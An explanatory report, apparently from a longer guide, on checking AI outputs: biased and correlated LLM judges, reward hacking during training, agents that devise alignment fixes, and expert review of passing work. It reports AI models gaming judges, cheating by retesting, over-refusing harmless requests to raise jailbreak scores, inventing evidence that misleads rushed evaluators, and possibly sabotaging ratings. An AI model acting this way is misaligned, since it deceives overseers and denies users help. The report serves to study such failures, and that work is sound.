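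A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The correlations come from one test and include false alarms as well as misses, so the shop's own figure could be quite different.

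Using a model from another company gives limited protection against shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points to this agreement. Accuracy had a larger effect, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched.

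Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. A shop that trained its assistant with a weaker judge could therefore penalise some of the assistant's best answers.

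A model acting as a judge can favor models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

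Goel and colleagues also had weaker models label training data for stronger ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its labeller. This is a reason to choose a labeller with different strengths from the model being trained, not simply the one with the highest score.

When a model produces training data, the model trained on it can pick up its habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The bias was stronger when the two were more closely related and when a model had written more of the training data. If one model writes the refund assistant's training examples and a related model grades the result, the assistant may score well partly because its answers resemble the grader's own.

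Most of the models in these 2025 studies are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors their classifier had been most confident about. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated them too. Some of these "errors" may be differences in convention, since the judges mostly graded more strictly than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten rules. That would still be a problem for the shop if its rules are unwritten, because several models could agree on a standard that nobody there holds.

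### How training exploits a judge

A judge's mistakes are fairly harmless if they stay rare. Training can make them common, because it favours whatever earns a high reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + the judge's biases + random noise

Training can raise the score by improving the answers or by appealing to the biases. In *reward hacking*, the score rises because of the biases while true quality stays the same or falls.

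Some invented figures show how this could affect the deadline judge. The assistant gives 100 wrong deadlines a month. The judge catches the 80 that the assistant states plainly, such as "you have 60 days", but misses the 20 that it only implies, such as "any time this summer is fine".

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly stated wrong deadlines | 80 | 5 |
| Implied wrong deadlines | 20 | 60 |
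| Failures the judge catches | 80 | 5 |
| Actual failures | 100 | 65 |

The judge catches 94% fewer failures after training, but the assistant makes only 35% fewer. The judge's recall has dropped from 80% to 8%, so if the shop still corrects its count with the old recall, it will estimate about six failures when there are 65. The shop's human-labelled test set can't reveal the drop because its conversations came from the assistant before training. The shop therefore needs people to label new conversations after every round of training that uses the judge.

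The assistant could also get a perfect score without exploiting any mistake by the judge. The judge passes a conversation if the assistant mentions no deadline, so the assistant could learn never to mention one and to send every customer to the policy page. Customers would then get less help.

One way to detect reward hacking is to compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 training steps, using a judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge can't explain a gap that widens during training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model has probably learned to exploit flaws in the training judge. However, if the model exploits a flaw that both judges miss, both scores will rise.

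Two methods make the rubric harder to exploit. Rubric Dropout, the method that gives that paper its name, leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the training target keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts.

### What people notice while labelling

A person who labels whether conversations get deadlines right also sees everything else in them. They may write a note about something unexpected, as the shop's reader did with the claim form and one of Beesetty's reviewers did with a faulty question. A model that returns a verdict for each criterion writes such notes only if prompted to, and they are useful only if somebody reads them.

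A team that has stopped labelling can't easily measure how much it loses this way, because it has no record of what its labellers would have noticed. The loss is probably smaller if outside contractors did the labelling than if the head of customer service did.

The shop can keep much of this benefit without giving up model labels. Each month, someone who knows the business could label 50 random conversations from the training data without seeing the model's labels, and note anything odd in a blank column. This takes about two and a half hours at the usual three minutes each.

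### AI agents that develop the fix

Once a failure has been identified and scored, an AI agent can also look for a way to train the model out of it. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested a related kind of automated research by having agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as the teacher. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The experiments used small open models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its production models.

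Chen and colleagues then studied repair directly, using ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, and a small open model that showed each one. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five sets of test questions, and the agents shared their scores before trying again.

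The researchers took several precautions against empty gains:

- The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions.
- The overall score was a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 10% on another gets 30%, although the ordinary average is 50%.
- A further benchmark remained hidden from the agents, to test whether the fix worked more widely.
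- A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code before each run and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
- Methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions were out of the running.

For every failure, the agents found a method that improved on the untrained model, both on the benchmarks they were trying to improve and on the hidden one. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also worked on larger models and nearly always reduced the failure in Petri audits, whose invented scenarios share no questions with the benchmarks.

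Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. On the same benchmarks, the best automated method beat the best human one for all seven failures. The comparison favored the agents, which could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people couldn't revise theirs. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so agents could also practically try many more methods in real work.

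In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that same audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

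### What a rising score can hide

Chen and colleagues removed some of the precautions and showed that they had mattered. When agents worked towards only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, their best method worked only on that benchmark's style of test. It closed 71% of the gap there, but 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and minus 12% on a third, meaning the model got worse.

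Refusing more often was another easy way to raise the score. On one *jailbreak* benchmark, which tests whether trick prompts can get a model to help with something harmful, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the others. One such model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and prepared a check for it. A shop that trains its assistant on wrong deadlines alone could end up with one that turns most questions away.

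The capability checks were less strict than Anthropic's summary suggests. According to the summary, the fixes didn't degrade capabilities, but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check could only detect drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Still, all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, this would happen about once in 1,000 tries, though the tests share prompts and so aren't fully independent.

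Better benchmark results didn't always mean a safer model in the audits. For deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 on the Petri audit and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, where lower is safer. The difference is within the margin of error, and Chen and colleagues audited too few methods to say whether the safety benefit levels off as benchmark results improve.

The researchers checked each benchmark by hand before accepting it, inspecting roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses. That should reveal a badly broken benchmark, but by the 3/*n* rule, 25 clean questions still allow a fault in up to about 12% of the rest. People did less of the checking after the runs, when Claude models searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods. Most were attempts to get a lucky score by retesting the same model. None of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

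Claude models therefore devised the fixes, monitored the agents, and served as both auditor and judge in Petri. Some of the benchmarks used fixed scoring rules, which are a partial safeguard, but a blind spot shared by Claude models could have gone undetected at every other stage.

### Did the agents discover any new failures?

Chen and colleagues don't report any alignment failure that the benchmarks didn't already cover, and their experiment wasn't designed to find one. People chose the ten failures, and each agent started from a written definition of the behaviour it had to fix. Petri generated new situations, but its judge scored them for the failure under study. The researchers had also prepared measurements for the side effects that came up, such as excessive refusals.

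The agents did discover training methods that beat the experts' proposals. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have no goal to work towards if a failure has no benchmark, perhaps because it is new or used to be too minor to measure. At the shop, an agent could probably reduce wrong deadlines, because the shop has a judge and labelled examples for them, but it couldn't have started on the invented claim forms until someone had noticed them.

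By Google DeepMind's account, people are still involved in most steps of everyday development at a large AI company. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in November, when he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

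Both statements can be true, because AI can contribute a great deal to research while people still set the pace. But the 88% figure measures involvement in writing code, and an engineer can steer a change by typing one instruction and accepting the result. It doesn't measure how often anyone read the changed model's output.

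## Checking passing scores by expert review, and the limits of reviewers

Suppose the shop retrains its assistant, and the new version passes every check on a month's 10,000 conversations. There may still be failures, since the invented claim forms once passed every check too. Someone who could have answered the customers well should therefore read a sample of the conversations that passed.

A check can also pass work that should fail. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks graded by automated tests. For 9.4% of the tasks, experienced engineers most often named weak tests as the fault, meaning tests that let incomplete work pass. AI agents auditing the same tasks found this fault in only 4.1%. The engineers saw only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so the true share of tasks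 with weak tests may be higher.

Teams tend to inspect failures and leave successes alone, which can push a score too high. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-grade answers on six benchmarks. On three of them, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a faulty grader, question or reference answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. But on these three benchmarks and a fourth, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference answer was still counted as correct.

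In a hypothetical test of 100 answers, 60 pass, five of them wrongly, and 40 fail, 10 of them wrongly. The true score is 65. A reviewer who corrects only the failures would report 70, which is as far from the true score as the original 60.

### How to run the review

The shop could do it like this:

1. Draw 50 conversations at random from those that passed every check.
2. Mix in 20 that experienced staff handled well and 10 with known failures, all in the same format, with nothing to show who or what wrote the replies.
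3. Have the reviewer accept or reject each one before seeing any automated verdict.
4. Record the main reason for each rejection, along with the reviewer's confidence and the time taken.
5. Have a second person review some of the same conversations independently, and discuss the disagreements afterwards.

The staff conversations show how often the reviewer rejects good work, and the known failures show how often the reviewer accepts bad work. Hiding the author keeps the reviewer from judging a machine's work more harshly or leniently than a person's. The recorded reasons matter most, because the shop needs a specific fault to fix, such as "never answered her question about the toaster", rather than just "rejected".

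OpenAI's audit followed a similar order. Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before reading the AI analysis. They passed disagreements on for further investigation.

### Code that passes its tests

The best evidence on passing outputs comes from programming, where automated tests are common and project maintainers routinely decide whether to accept changes. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a pilot in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR staff read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. They estimated that the four would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each.

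Those reviewers didn't maintain the projects, so in March 2026 METR published a larger study with people who did. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 reported issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that counts a problem as solved if the project's tests pass. Five models wrote the changes: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

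METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they would in real life, and didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, gave a main reason, and estimated how close the change was to acceptable. METR counted any change that had failed the tests as rejected.

After METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests wouldn't have gone into the project. The result hardly changed when METR counted as accepted every change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

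The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons:

- The change didn't fix the reported issue, or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could in principle catch the first two. The third, code quality, depends more on what the maintainers want from their code. GPT-5 did substantially worse on it than the Anthropic models, while the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved it.

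The choice of grader also changes how capable a model looks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, that length is about 50 minutes when based on the automated tests and about eight minutes when based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact figures are unreliable because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

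### Adjusting for maintainers who reject good work

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without identifying them as such. The maintainers accepted only 68%, though on average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable. METR concludes that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective.

A model whose work was as good as the accepted human changes would therefore score about 68%, not 100%. METR allows for this by dividing:

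adjusted score = share of AI changes accepted / share of known-good human changes accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap between the automated and maintainer scores would have been 35 points instead of 24.

The correction is rough because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the corrected value of the 34% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Some maintainers may also have recognised changes that were already in their project, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

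Dividing also assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. Suppose they review every change and accept 68% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Correcting for both errors, as the shop did with its deadline judge, gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41% good changes rather than 50%. METR mixed in known-good work but no known-bad work, so it couldn't estimate how often maintainers accept bad work. The shop could estimate this at least roughly from its 10 known failures.

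### When the tests are wrong

The automated tests might also have rejected good changes. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work for only one of the 27 issues. The sample wasn't random, and one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems from the same benchmark. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. One test required a specific function name that the description never mentioned.

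The two results are compatible, because OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Faulty problems are overrepresented in that set, since even correct solutions fail them. The faulty problems OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full benchmark. METR reviewed failures by a mix of models, and most of those failures were graded correctly. As models improve, faulty tests will probably cause a growing share of the remaining failures, which would make expert review of failures more useful.

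### What METR's result doesn't cover

Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also reviewed the changes without their usual automated tools, and the issues were old and came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

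The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 24-point gap isn't an estimate for current models. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but when METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

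### How well reviewers agree

If maintainers reject a third of accepted human work, other reviewers may be unreliable too. People can agree well on a clearly defined failure category, as Beesetty's native speakers did, and they agree best about what they can see. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers read the same 32 runs by agents that operate a computer while programming. They agreed every time on whether the agent had looked at the relevant behaviour on screen, but less often on how it had interpreted that behaviour or diagnosed the problem.

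Reviewers agree much less about where a long run first went wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 310 pairs of labels that computer science graduate students had given to the same failed runs. The two students picked the same step in 40.3% of the pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts settled the disagreements before anyone scored a model. The models scored poorly, but finding the official step a quarter of the time looks better given how often the students disagreed about it.

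Review is difficult partly because transcripts can be long. A reviewer can check one of the shop's conversations in three minutes, but agents' transcripts take far longer. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial workflow. *Counsel* (2026) reports averages of about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a coding run. At 20 minutes each, 50 transcripts take nearly 17 hours.

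Even 30 minutes isn't enough to read some runs in full. The failed searches in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, or roughly 49,000 words. Reading that many words at 240 a minute would take more than three hours, and checking them would take longer. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), thorough review of a single transcript is often feasible only with AI assistance.

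Long sessions presumably make reviewers less careful, but there is little direct evidence of this. In a related test by METR, maintainers reviewed different models' solutions to the same issue over several rounds, and their decisions showed no clear drift between rounds. However, the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a fall in the acceptance rate of nearly six percentage points per round, so shuffling the order of reviews and keeping sessions short are still sensible precautions.

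### Wrong answers that persuade

A reviewer who is short of time may judge an answer by how it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this, tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage.

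In one version, training raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved from 41.0% to 65.1%, but hardly made the models more accurate. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. In a separate programming test, evaluators had 10 minutes, and their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

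The training half of this result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model scoring the answers never saw the passage. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to produce answers that sound correct. When they fixed both faults and used a newer model in one of the setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

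Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the original study, and their criticism mostly doesn't affect it. People approved more of the persuasive answers, however those answers came about. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator would have had to read some 1,250 words a minute to finish one in time. The original study is better evidence about rushed reviewers than about what ordinary training does to models.

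Evaluators in the more recent *Plausibility as Failure* had similar habits. They often skimmed or matched keywords, and had trouble spotting contradictions in fluent answers. Some answers, like the shop's invented claim form, offered something related, such as a similar policy, when the model lacked the information. The evaluators rarely marked these down.

### Tools that help people read

AI assistance can save reading time, but it can also pass the model's mistakes on to the reader. In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

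For long transcripts, researchers now often have a model prepare a draft. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 1,794 runs by programming agents and cited evidence for each label. Two people then checked each complete run and made the final decisions. Their agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.78 and 0.94, but if both started from the same draft, they may sometimes have agreed because they accepted the same mistake. OpenAI avoids this by requiring engineers to make their own judgment before reading the AI analysis, though this saves less time.

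In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested a more elaborate aid that turned the raw record of a failed programming run into a diagram, a written explanation and a list of suggested fixes. Twenty people each studied three failures, one as a raw record, one with an explanation from a general-purpose chatbot and one with the aid's full report.

| Participants | Raw record | Chatbot explanation | Full report |
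|---|---|---|---|
| 10 software developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| 10 non-technical staff | 18% | 52% | 76% |

*Accuracy in identifying the root cause*

The developers also took less time with the full report, 3.0 minutes compared with 8.4 with the raw record. These gains are large, but they come from a small study of failures by a GPT-4 agent on short exercises. The report also stated a cause, so participants could do well by repeating it. The system had put about one in five failures in the wrong category, and the figures don't show how participants did when its explanation was wrong.

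A larger study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), did measure that. In it, an AI rater and online workers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for accuracy. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most frequent verdict was taken as its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

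The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for just those sentences corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong, and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

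Jain and colleagues then varied what people saw when judging the difficult sentences. Showing search results with selected quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to about 85%, when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when people saw the quotations alone and their judgments were combined by majority vote.

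The benefit faded with practice. In a later round, the more experienced workers got 82.7% right without any help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, including verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. These were online workers, not experts, but the shop can easily apply the result by having its review screen show the order record and the relevant line of the refund policy, and hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has decided.

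### When the model corrects the expert

So far, the human answer has mostly served as the standard, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model was better. Physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each.

Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the physicists' solutions, and the researchers marked them as errors. The researchers then looked more closely and consulted the physicists, who found subtle mistakes in their own work. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every disputed case.

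A reviewer who assumes that the reference is right would have recorded these as the model's failures, and a developer might have trained the model on the wrong answers. When a strong model disagrees with an expert, it makes sense to check both, because the model can be wrong too. In a second test without web search, Astra wrongly dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

If the model and the expert make the same mistake, the answer passes and nobody has a reason to recheck it, as they would after a disagreement. Shared mistakes are possible here because some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems. A team could guard against them by having another expert rework a few of the problems where the model and the expert agreed.

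### Is it correct, and is it what we wanted?

Reviewers can help answer two questions, and a model that outperforms them affects each differently. The first is whether an answer is correct, which doesn't depend on who asks. As models improve, a reviewer's opinion on this adds less, and other evidence has to replace it, such as a test, an independent calculation or a computer-checked proof. In the DeepMind study, people improved on the AI rater only for the 15% or so of sentences where its confidence was lowest, and with a better rater that share would probably be smaller.

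Whether an output is what people wanted depends on those people. A maintainer who finds a working change too wordy for the project isn't making a mistake that a more skilled reviewer would avoid. OpenAI's testers didn't need to outperform GPT-4o at any task to sense that it was slightly off. Even a computer-checked proof needs a reader, because the program checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one they cared about.

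In physics, Chandra and colleagues similarly found that agents asked for new research problems tend to dwell on details physicists find uninteresting. The agents also weren't good at giving up on a problem that is too hard and finding an easier one still worth solving. These are the researchers' impressions from their own experience, and they couldn't quantify them.

A model might still apply people's preferences more consistently than one reviewer does, as it might when ranking failures. The maintainers' 68% makes this more plausible. Jain and colleagues reply that people's values keep changing, and that a model is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. For example, if the shop has never decided what to do about faulty goods after day 30, the model has no preference to predict yet.

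They also argue that even a capable model might deliberately sabotage the rating, so people shouldn't rely on its verdicts until they have better ways to supervise it. It is uncertain whether people could catch such a model by reading, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models in Anthropic's blind audit to hide from auditors.

In practice the two questions are hard to keep apart. Suppose a customer returns one item from an order with two overlapping discounts, and the assistant explains the refund clearly and kindly. The manager approves because this is how the shop wants to treat people. But the refund is $12 too low, which the manager can't see without recalculating it. The shop should have a program check the amount first and show the manager the result alongside the conversation.
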